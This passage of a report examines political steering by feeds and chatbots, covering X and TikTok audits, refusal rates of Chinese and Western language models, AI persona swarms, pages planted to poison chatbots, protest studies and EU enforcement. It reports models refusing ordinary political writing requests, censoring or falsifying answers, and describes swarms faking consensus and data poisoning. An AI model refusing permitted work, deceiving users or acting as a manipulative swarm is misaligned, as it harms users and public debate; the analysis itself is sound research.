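Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and critics suspect him of using its ranking to promote himself and the politics he favours. His account came out ahead in the audit of Twitter's feed, and the X experiment found extra conservative posts, but neither finding settles whether he ordered anything. The audit covered only a period after the sale, and the ranking seems to have favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

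A better test would run the same audit before and after a change of owner. It would also compare Musk's account with others that had about as many likes and replies. Popularity would explain his 1,236 extra appearances if those accounts had gained about as many, but not if they had gained 300.

Outsiders can search the ranking code that X released in January 2026 for a rule that favours a named account, but that code can't show what X was running in 2023. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Faddoul reports that X and its defenders called the fine an attack on free speech. The fine concerned what X discloses and did not establish that X steers its feed. Deliberate political steering of X's ranking therefore remains an allegation.

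### TikTok's American owners

On 22 January 2026, TikTok moved its American business into a joint venture with mostly American owners. The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The joint venture sets moderation rules and will retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The retraining is meant to keep the feed "free from outside manipulation", according to a company memo quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

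Critics instead feared manipulation from inside. Oracle's Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. The law that forced TikTok's sale also effectively let the president choose the new owners, as law professor Anupam Chander says in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

Within days, users accused TikTok of suppressing videos about raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced an investigation. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reported that his office said it had confirmed instances of TikTok suppressing content critical of Trump. At the end of January, Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation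 into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed the investigation as under deliberation.

TikTok blamed a power outage, and eight academics tested that explanation in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked more than 100,000 public videos, some with political keywords such as "ICE", "Alex Pretti", "Trump" and "Epstein", and others with non-political ones such as "recipe" and "Oscar". Political censorship should reduce only the political videos, while a technical fault should reduce both kinds.

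Posts on every topic dropped almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the outage. Posts about ICE and Pretti recovered about 24 hours later, and total views began to rebound for both political and non-political videos. A winter storm was cutting power across much of the eastern United States, including around Oracle's data centres in Virginia. Reason (2026) found that people posting about HIV or being ill had also reported zero views. Pretti had died the day before the outage, and many people were therefore posting about him when the app failed.

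This is good evidence against broad suppression of those topics in January, but it can't rule out something narrower. Suppose 10,000 posts a day mention ICE, and the number normally varies by 1,000. Hiding the 200 that give the time and place of a protest would lower the total by 2%. That drop would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, but it might keep the protest small. Good Authority's team also had no access to private messages, so they couldn't check the claim that TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein" there.

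A TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the new investors took over. Benjamin Guinaudeau, who led the analysis, told NPR that outsiders can't verify anything TikTok says about this. Even if the spokeswoman's statement is true, it covers only the first weeks, before the planned retraining could have had much effect. A test from January can't show how the algorithm behaves after later retraining.

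Anyone who audits TikTok's retrained algorithm will need to know how the old one behaved. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 automated accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican videos, then recorded more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts received from theirs. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats.

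TikTok replied that an "artificial experiment with fake accounts" doesn't reflect how people use the app, according to Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*. The objection has some merit, because the accounts imitated new users with short histories. PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* mentions that the imbalance may reflect differences in the kinds of video political creators uploaded. So the imbalance isn't evidence that ByteDance ordered it. If a later audit finds the same imbalance, the new owners won't have caused it, because it existed before they took over.

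Good Authority's team warn that false accusations can do harm through a "Suspect's Dividend": a company that expects to be accused of currying favour with the government whatever it does may decide to curry favour and collect the benefits. They offer no evidence that any company has reasoned this way, but their argument is a good reason to test a suspicion before announcing it as fact.

### What Chinese language models refuse to answer

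China is the clearest case of deliberate steering because its orders are public law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require systems to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Their other stated aims are to encourage innovation and protect privacy and public safety. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

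The censorship itself is left to the companies, which the regulator can fine or close. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured the results by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, typically 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, as well as some less sensitive subjects. When the questions were in Chinese, the models refused to answer at these rates:

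| Model | Year tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false or misleading. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the system that blocks foreign websites and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. However, the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese, was about 8%, and some of the errors may come from thin training data rather than censorship.

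Pan and Xu tested two possible reasons why Chinese models refuse more often. The first is that Chinese text is already censored. If that were the main cause, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. Refusals did rise in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The second is that the Chinese models' developers have different customers and fewer resources. If that were the main cause, their models should also refuse more on harmless subjects, but their gap with foreign models mostly closed on the 30 less sensitive questions.

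The timing also suggests that regulation caused the refusals, though this is weaker evidence. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, but the academic group that made it may also have had different priorities. Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation was the cause.

In its report on a 2025 campaign, the regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". This confirms that the government wants such filtering and checks for it. But the campaign can't explain BaiChuan's 60%, because Pan and Xu tested a version from 2023.

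They did not measure what users learned. They expect people who know little about politics to lose the most, since people who test the system by asking about a banned subject already know the answer. Users can also run into a filter by accident. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Why audits report such different rates

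*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. This is consistent with the 36% that Pan and Xu found, because the later audit covered a wide range of social issues and DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated in Chinese political topics. A model that refused 36% of sensitive questions and answered everything else would refuse 2.5% overall if about 7% of the questions were sensitive. An ordinary user would notice something closer to the low rate, but the high rate is more relevant to someone trying to find out about a protest.

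A benchmark that counts every refusal as good behaviour can also make a censored model look safe. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with the kinds of claims that influence campaigns spread. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those critical of China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests. For ten of the nineteen models, the drop was less than 10 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests (83%) than with the benign ones (70%).

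*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own service with 646 politically sensitive prompts in February and March 2025. The censorship it recorded included an error message, "Content Exists Risk", in place of an answer. A filter like that can sit outside the model, so a company that runs an open DeepSeek model on its own servers might avoid it, but the model would still leave out whatever it learned to omit in training.

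### Refusals by models built elsewhere

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in March 2026. It asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia.

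On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models, as these eight show:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
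| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Most of the models refused to write flyers more often than poems, so they were least helpful when people wanted to act together. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, although those laws did not apply to the person asking. Other refusals mentioned the danger to protesters. That danger is real in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, but a resident of either country may be better able to assess it than the model.

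The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, and its results don't suggest a simple policy of obeying foreign law. Google's two models behaved very differently, although a company policy would presumably cover both. Refusals were also unusually common for Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech. The models may have learned from their training text that certain governments are dangerous to criticise. If so, the original censorship was deliberate, but its effect on what a user in Australia can get from the models is unintended.

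The DeepSeek models did not stand out here as they had in other audits. This may be partly because the Board accessed them through Google's and Microsoft's servers and turned off those companies' additional filters. The Board also asked for criticism of ten governments rather than facts about one.

Refusing to write a flyer probably does little practical harm while alternatives exist. The person can see the refusal, and can write the flyer themselves or try one of the two models that never refused. A refusal would matter more if a popular app relied on a single model and users didn't know which one.

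### How a swarm could fake agreement

Outsiders don't control the feed or the chatbot, so they have to get their messages through it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that outsiders could soon do this with AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that pose as different people and coordinate in secret. Older networks of automated accounts were easy to find because they mostly repeated one script, but each member of a swarm could have its own memory, writing style and daily routine.

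Suppose a developer wants the land under Amina's clinic. Software maps who talks to whom in the town and finds a residents' group in which 30 people post regularly. Twenty artificial personas posing as residents join over several weeks and chat about bin collections and lost cats. Later, a few of them remark that the clinic across town is better. The software tries several versions of the remark, keeps those that attract the most agreement, and has other personas repeat the idea in different words.

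The swarm now makes up 20 of the group's 50 regular participants. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think. Residents who still want the clinic open might also stay home if they think most people have given up.

Fake agreement also destroys information. If 101 people judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If one operator runs all 101 accounts, they reflect a single dishonest judgement, and readers who treat the accounts as independent would be far too confident in the majority view.

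Schroeder and colleagues predict what is likely to happen, but they do not measure an actual swarm of this kind. They expect people to keep directing swarms in the near term while the software gradually makes more of the adjustments itself. They cite AI-generated fakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, which show that people tried to sway voters but not that they changed any votes.

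In 2016, the Russian Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited the campaign, and that language models remove those limits. They may be right about cost and quality, but the audience may also have been narrow because few people wanted to follow such accounts. Cheaper messages wouldn't solve that problem. A swarm of AI accounts would have to join communities that its targets already use.

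Detection would be hard because current methods look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, and a swarm would avoid that. Exposure might not end the harm. Some operators may even welcome it, because residents who learn that 20 of their neighbours were fake may start to doubt the other 30. Real people will also be falsely accused of being bots, and a newcomer to the group who writes in support of the clinic would be an easy target.

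### Pages written for chatbots to absorb

Outsiders can also try to influence chatbots by publishing text for them to find. If a developer collects the pages and its filters keep them, a later model may learn from them in training. This could take months, but the claims would then be part of the model. A page could also influence replies soon after it appears, because many chatbots search the web while answering.

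Planted pages should influence chatbots most on obscure subjects. If three honest pages discuss Amina's clinic and someone publishes 30 misleading ones, a chatbot that reads ten of the 33 at random will read about nine misleading pages on average. Thirty misleading pages would hardly matter among 100,000 about a presidential election. Search systems don't choose pages at random, though, and one that favours established news sites would be harder to manipulate.

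The pro-Russian "Pravda" network of websites is the best-known suspected example. The number of articles such a network publishes measures only the attempt. To measure the network's reach, an auditor could take false claims that appear almost nowhere else, ask several chatbots about them, and count how often the chatbots repeat them as true. Repeating the test with web search on and off would help separate claims a model found online from claims it learned in training. The choice of questions would matter as much as it did for DeepSeek, since a chatbot might often repeat falsehoods when asked about the network's claims but rarely when asked the questions people normally ask. The audit also wouldn't show how many users believed the answers.

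Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could fill the web with invented conversations that later models would learn from, but they don't estimate how often this works. Pan and Xu cite a 2024 working paper by Messing and colleagues for the related finding that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data and affect what models produce. So official text can influence a model, although most of it was presumably written for human readers.

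Owners can do the same thing more easily because they choose the training data. Faddoul describes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Musk launched in October 2025, as a source of training data for Grok and an "anti-woke" alternative to Wikipedia. Measuring how much Grokipedia has changed Grok's answers would require comparing versions trained with and without it.

### Cases that nobody caught

The known cases are a poor sample of all deliberate steering. Suppose there have been 100 cases, 20 clumsy and 80 subtle, and outsiders catch half of the clumsy ones but only one in 40 of the subtle ones. They would know of ten clumsy cases and two subtle ones. Most of the steering they knew about would look crude and fail quickly, even though most steering was subtle and lasted longer.

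The Grok episode of May 2025 was about as easy to catch as steering can be, because the chatbot brought up unrelated subjects in public replies that hundreds of people could compare. An instruction to be slightly less helpful to people planning a strike would have attracted much less attention. It might also have had more effect, since it could have stayed in place for months.

False alarms make steering look more common than it is. Users found many TikTok videos missing during the outage, and a tally of complaints would have counted each one as censorship. People are also quicker to suspect an owner whose politics they dislike, so they may overlook steering by one they trust.

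The evidence also depends on what outsiders can test. Researchers know a good deal about Chinese language models because anyone can put the same question to a model 100 times and compare its answers with those of a foreign model. TikTok's algorithm is harder to study because nobody outside the company can show the same video to the same audience under the old version and the new one.

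## Evidence from protests, censorship and internet shutdowns

Outsiders can study what happens when a whole channel of communication opens or closes, even though they can't rerun a company's old algorithm on the same audience. Mobile phones and social networks reached some places earlier than others, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with politics. Researchers call such cases natural experiments because the differences in access are roughly like those created by random assignment. Several of these studies also count protests and strikes, which the feed experiments did not.

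### A social network and the Russian protests of 2011

In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in that month's parliamentary elections. Cities with more users of VK, the country's most popular social network, had more protests, but people who join social networks may be more inclined to protest.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, tried to isolate VK's effect on protest participation by using the way the network first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited other students through a university forum and approved each account himself. Their friends and relatives back home joined early, which gave VK a lasting lead in the students' home towns.

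If two similar cities each sent 100 students to the university over 15 years, but one sent 50 in Durov's years and the other sent 20, the difference could easily be chance, yet VK would have spread sooner in the first city. The researchers used the number of students in Durov's five-year group as an instrumental variable, the method used in the LinkedIn trials, and adjusted for how many studied there earlier or later. They estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the elections by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK's popularity in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested before VK existed.

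A later correction weakens the evidence for this estimate. In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities, which distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. With the right coordinates, student numbers hardly predicted VK use. The F statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength that economists generally want to be at least 10, fell from about 11 to 0.7.

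They consider this a technical problem, because the two distances are almost perfectly correlated. They prefer driving distances, which restore the instrument's strength and, they report, leave the results qualitatively unchanged. This is plausible, but the two distances together contain some information. In the corrected analysis, VK had more users in cities close to St Petersburg for their distance from Moscow, and student numbers may partly have reflected that closeness. Cities that sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests after the correction. Whether VK was the reason depends more on how one adjusts for geography.

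The size of the effect is also uncertain. A comparison of cities that uses the same controls but not the instrumental variable suggests that having 10% more VK users was associated with a rise of only about 0.6 percentage points in the probability of a protest. One version of the corrected analysis gives a range of about 2 to 20 points.

VK seems to have increased protest by helping people organise rather than by turning them against the government. Cities with more VK users gave the ruling party more votes, and weeks before the elections their residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023), a later summary, reports that activists created VK groups for almost every city that had a protest and used them to exchange practical details. VK's effect was stronger in larger cities, where organising is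 harder, and it appeared only above a certain level of use, as one would expect if people wait for enough others to join.

Protests were also smaller where people were split between VK and Facebook, though this effect is clear only in larger cities. The researchers measured the split as the chance that two randomly chosen users belong to different networks. If 90% use one network and 10% the other, that chance is 18%, and with an even split it is 50%. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, so the split probably didn't keep people uninformed, but it would have made it harder for them to organise. This is a drawback of relying on competition between networks to prevent misuse.

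### Mobile phones and recessions in Africa

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) studied protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, comparing areas of about 55 by 55 kilometres within the same country. Lightning damages phone equipment, so mobile coverage spread more slowly where storms were frequent. The researchers used this difference in coverage because it had little to do with politics. Before mobile phones arrived, areas with more lightning had neither more nor fewer protests than other areas.

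The study found no average effect of coverage on protest over the whole period, but it did find an effect during recessions. When a country's economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per head rose 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was strongest in cities, in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

Most of these phones offered little beyond calls and text messages, and internet access did not explain the results. Journalists might hear about more protests from places with phones, but people's own answers to the Afrobarometer, a survey of African public opinion, follow the same pattern.

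In the survey, when the share of fellow citizens who protested was 10 percentage points higher, each person's probability of protesting was about 6.5 points higher. If this effect is causal, c is 0.65 in the earlier formula a = d / (1 − c), and a change that directly brings out 1% of people would eventually bring out almost 3%. The true value of c may be lower, because people in the same place often share grievances that a survey doesn't record.

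Tests of a mediating system can give different results in recessions and in better times. A company might try out a new filter in a prosperous year and find that it has no effect on protest, but the same filter could have a large effect in a recession, when many more people have a reason to protest.

*Facebook Causes Protests* (2019), a comparison of many countries, found that Facebook's effect on protests was stronger where governments were either very accountable or hardly accountable at all. It found no evidence that protest replaced other kinds of political participation.

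### How researchers inferred what Chinese censors want

Censorship in China is closer to what a mediating system could do, because censors remove some messages and leave others. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites. Their software saved posts soon after they appeared and later checked which ones were gone. When an event that might bring crowds onto the streets set off a burst of posts, censors removed a large share of them, whether they supported the government or attacked it. Censors left much of the criticism of leaders and policies online.

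But posts about protests differ from other posts in many ways, and this method misses anything that censors stop before it appears. In an experiment published in 2014, the three researchers opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted their own posts. They randomly varied whether each post concerned an event that might lead to collective action and whether it supported or criticised the government. Posts about such events were again more likely to disappear, while criticism made little difference. The researchers concluded that the government cares more about collective action than about complaints.

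In 2019, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky questioned how tolerant the censors were. They argued that some of the surviving criticism came from consultations in which the government had asked for comments. If so, its survival is weaker evidence of how censors treat uninvited criticism.

Other researchers found that many posts about protests also stay online. Stockholm University's *Social media and traditional media in China* describes work that found millions of them, and even more posts explicitly alleging corruption. This needn't contradict the earlier studies. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) cites the 2013 study for a deletion rate of up to 13% on sensitive topics such as collective action. That is far above the rate for ordinary posts, but it would still leave at least 87 of every 100 posts online.

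### Protests that spread without invitations

Qin and colleagues studied the effects of the surviving posts. Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, launched in August 2009 and had more than 500 million registered users by the end of 2012. The researchers used 13.2 billion posts, about 4 million of which mentioned protests or strikes. They compiled their list of protests from Radio Free Asia, a Washington-based broadcaster, because China publishes no official figures.

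The researchers measured the connection between two cities by how often Weibo users in one reposted messages from the other on subjects other than protests and strikes. Cities with close connections on Weibo may also have similar industries, or more phone calls and visits between them. To allow for this, they measured how protests had spread between the same cities before Weibo existed, and counted only the change after it launched.

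After a protest in one city, Weibo raised the probability of a protest in some other city within two days by 34% relative to its usual level. For strikes, the increase was 21%. Protests mostly spread to others about the same cause, but some spread across causes, such as from corruption to pollution.

The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations of the years to 2013, with and without Weibo, and recorded the largest wave of protests in any one week of 2013:

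| | Without Weibo | With Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the largest wave | 11 cities, 6% of China's population | 28 cities, 15% |
| Size that the largest wave had a 5% chance of reaching | 15 cities, 8% | 40 cities, 22% |

The simulations with Weibo matched the real protest waves fairly well, but the figures from simulations without Weibo can't be checked against real events. These figures also count everyone living in cities that had a protest, not just the people who took part.

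Weibo had this effect although it carried hardly any invitations to protest. In a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests, 15 called for action, and users reposted those 15 times in total. Two posts gave a time and place. By contrast, 164 posts discussed what had caused a protest, and users reposted them 3,389 times. Readers may have concluded from such posts that the authorities were tolerating protest for the moment, or they may have become angry. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

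Some invitations may have circulated before censors found them. Censors make about 90% of their deletions within a day of posting, but 28% of reposts happen within an hour. Qin and colleagues estimate that about a third of a deleted post's potential audience sees it before censors remove it. They still think invitations were too rare to explain the effect. Staff at the China Labour Bulletin, an organisation that follows Chinese workers' disputes, told them that strikers arrange the details in private messages and use Weibo to attract attention.

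These results weaken the assumption, in the example of Amina's clinic, that hiding the invitation is enough to keep people at home. If her neighbours read that people in other towns are protesting against clinic closures, they may arrange a meeting by text message. A censor would then have to hide that news too.

According to Qin and colleagues, posts complaining about unpaid wages or a corrupt official show the government where trouble is building and which local officials to watch. The government would lose this information if it censored the posts, but protests would continue to spread if it left them online.

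### Uncensored news that few students read

In an 18-month experiment, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free software for getting around China's internet censorship. About half never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

The researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news, for example by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. Many of these students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events and came to trust the government less, but they told their roommates little of what they had learned.

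So censorship can last partly because people don't look for what they are missing. A feed or an assistant could have the same effect without blocking anything, by leaving out a subject that most people won't search for. It could also bring the subject up, as the quizzes did. The experiment doesn't show whether better-informed students would have protested, because it measured knowledge, opinions and intentions, and there was no large movement for them to join.

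### What happens when a government cuts the network

Early on 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began, Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access and much of the mobile phone network. In a 2014 study, Navid Hassanpour examined where Egyptians protested before and after the cut and found that protests spread to many more places that day. He suggested that the cut alerted people who had paid no attention to the protests, sent people outside to find out what was going on, and left local groups to act without instructions from the centre.

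The cut also created common knowledge. Millions of people lost their connections at once, and each could guess that everyone else had too and that the government was worried.

But 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had already called for large protests after midday prayers, so crowds would have set out from mosques all over Cairo even if the phones had worked. Enikolopov and colleagues include Hassanpour's work among studies of the timing of protests, which they think can show associations but not the causal effect of having social media. The case is evidence that a shutdown doesn't reliably stop a protest, but it is weaker evidence that this shutdown made the protests spread.

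Comparing many shutdowns doesn't solve the problem, because governments tend to cut the network when they expect trouble. Even if protests followed 40% of shutdowns and happened on only 5% of ordinary days, shutdowns could still have prevented half of the protests that would otherwise have followed them.

In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Within days, huge protests broke out against corruption and the ban, the government lifted the ban, and the prime minister resigned. Anger about corruption had already been growing, and police killed protesters on the first day, so the ban was only one of several causes. But it seems to have given people with different complaints a shared reason to protest at the same time.

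### How common shutdowns are

The most widely used count of internet shutdowns comes from the annual report of KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 366 organisations from 106 countries. The latest edition is Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising repression meets global resistance* (2026). KeepItOn recorded 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*. Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* reports that 55 countries had shutdowns in 2024, and that conflict was the most common trigger in 2025 for the third year in a row, which means many of that year's shutdowns were not responses to protest.

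Myanmar had at least 95 internet shutdowns in 2025, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*. Russia repeatedly disrupted access, citing the threat of drones, though Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) also links the disruptions to major political events. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* notes widespread reports of a national shutdown in Tanzania on election day in October 2025. It also lists local shutdowns, such as one in a district of Odisha, India, that cut mobile and broadband service for nearly a week during unrest.

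The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026) reports that 75 shutdowns in 33 countries continued into 2026. Some of these block particular communications platforms but leave the rest of the internet working.

The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* lists 916 events over seven years, about as many as KeepItOn recorded in the last three. The two organisations evidently count different things, so combining their figures into one trend would be a mistake. In the Internet Society's data, 71% of shutdowns lasted a day or less.

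### Why filtering is quieter than a shutdown

Governments have good reasons to keep shutdowns short. A shutdown stops shops from taking payments and officials from reaching their own staff, and everybody notices it. A filter that hides only a movement's posts avoids these disruptions and is harder to notice, so it can stay in place for years without showing people that the government is worried.

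Human censors already filter selectively, but they can't read everything. At ten seconds a post, reading the 13.2 billion posts in the Weibo study would take about 37 million hours, or more than 4,000 people working full time for the whole period. Weibo relied on software that held back posts with sensitive keywords, and on people who deleted other posts after some users had seen them. A language model could read every post before publication and might recognise an invitation that contains no forbidden word, such as a suggestion to "go for a walk" outside the town hall, so that it could be blocked before anyone saw it. The model would also make mistakes, such as blocking posts from people who really were suggesting a walk.

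Quiet filtering might also weaken the trade-off that Qin and colleagues describe. If a government deletes complaints openly, people may stop making them. But if it leaves each complaint visible to its writer and shows it to hardly anyone else, people may keep posting complaints and officials can keep reading them. The government would learn about unpaid wages in one city without workers elsewhere hearing of them. This would work only until writers noticed that they never got replies, and nobody has measured how long that takes.

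None of these studies varied an AI system's choices. The Russian and African studies compare places with more and less access to a channel, and the Chinese ones concern censorship by people and simple keyword software. Having VK at all may matter much more than the order in which it shows posts. But steering could also have a larger effect than losing a network, because a ranking system could promote false reports that a protest is over.

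Enikolopov and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise, because the Russian protests were unexpected and the government had no time to prepare. A government that expects people to organise online can censor invitations in advance or flood the network with its own messages.

There is even less evidence on coordination between states. Researchers can compare 625 Russian cities but only about 200 countries, and the most important negotiations are rare. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. That suggests leaders thought a better channel would help, but there is no way to know how later crises would have gone without it.

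Staggered product launches may still allow a natural experiment on AI mediation itself. Companies often launch features in some countries or languages before others, and delays caused by translation work or a shortage of computing power have little to do with local politics. If researchers knew when AI summaries or a new ranking model arrived in each place, they could compare the number of protests, strikes and public meetings that followed with the number in places that didn't have the feature yet.

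## Laws, audits and design changes meant to keep mediation correctable

Companies seldom publish the records needed to compare places that received a new feature at different times. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, which took full effect in 2024, requires the largest platforms to open some of their records. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe it as the first law above the national level to address how transparent and controllable recommendation software is.

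### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a law firm's summary, includes these:

- publish the main criteria that the recommendation software uses, and any settings that change them;
- offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning on a record of what the user has done;
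- assess the risks the service creates for society, and reduce them;
- give data to regulators and to researchers whom regulators have vetted;
- undergo an independent audit every year.

Requiring platforms to publish their ranking criteria helps mainly against misuse. If a company said it ranked posts by predicted likes while secretly boosting its owner, a regulator would only have to prove that the statement was false. The requirement does less to prevent unintended steering. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to disclose the most significant criteria and explain why users see what they see. In 2018, Facebook could have truthfully listed comments and reshares, and few readers would have guessed that political parties would become more negative as a result.

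Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, concluded that transparency duties prevent neither distorted competition nor ideological bias, and might remain "a paper tiger". This is a fair criticism of the published criteria, but access to data could achieve more. *Regulating high-reach AI* notes that platforms' terms of service had long hampered independent research. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), researchers with data would check the companies' own risk assessments and give auditors material to work from.

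Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without profiling, according to an EU official quoted in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). The rest may prefer the personalised feed or may never have found the setting. Either way, the option won't restore the audience of a movement whose posts the main feed ranks low.

Risk assessments depend on what a company decides to examine. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok's assessments did identify some of the problems regulators later raised. This is some evidence that the duty to assess risks can make a company look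 for faults in its own system, though regulators say TikTok neither analysed the problems properly nor did enough about them.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act against the largest platforms. By December 2026 it had announced 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two of the three, AliExpress (fined €550 million) and Temu (fined €200 million), are online shops.

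The third is X, which was fined €120 million for violations including misleading blue checkmarks and a refusal to give researchers access to public data. X is appealing, but it has also proposed changes, including wider data access and an independent audit (Gulf News, *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*). The Commission accepted them on 15 July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). If X carries out the plan, outsiders will be better able to test the suspicions about its ranking.

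The case closest to unintended steering concerns TikTok. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the app's feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. Officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to ranking by engagement. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains the reasoning that the software gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want, so someone who watches a weight-loss video for a long time and then presses "not interested" may get more of the same. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly.

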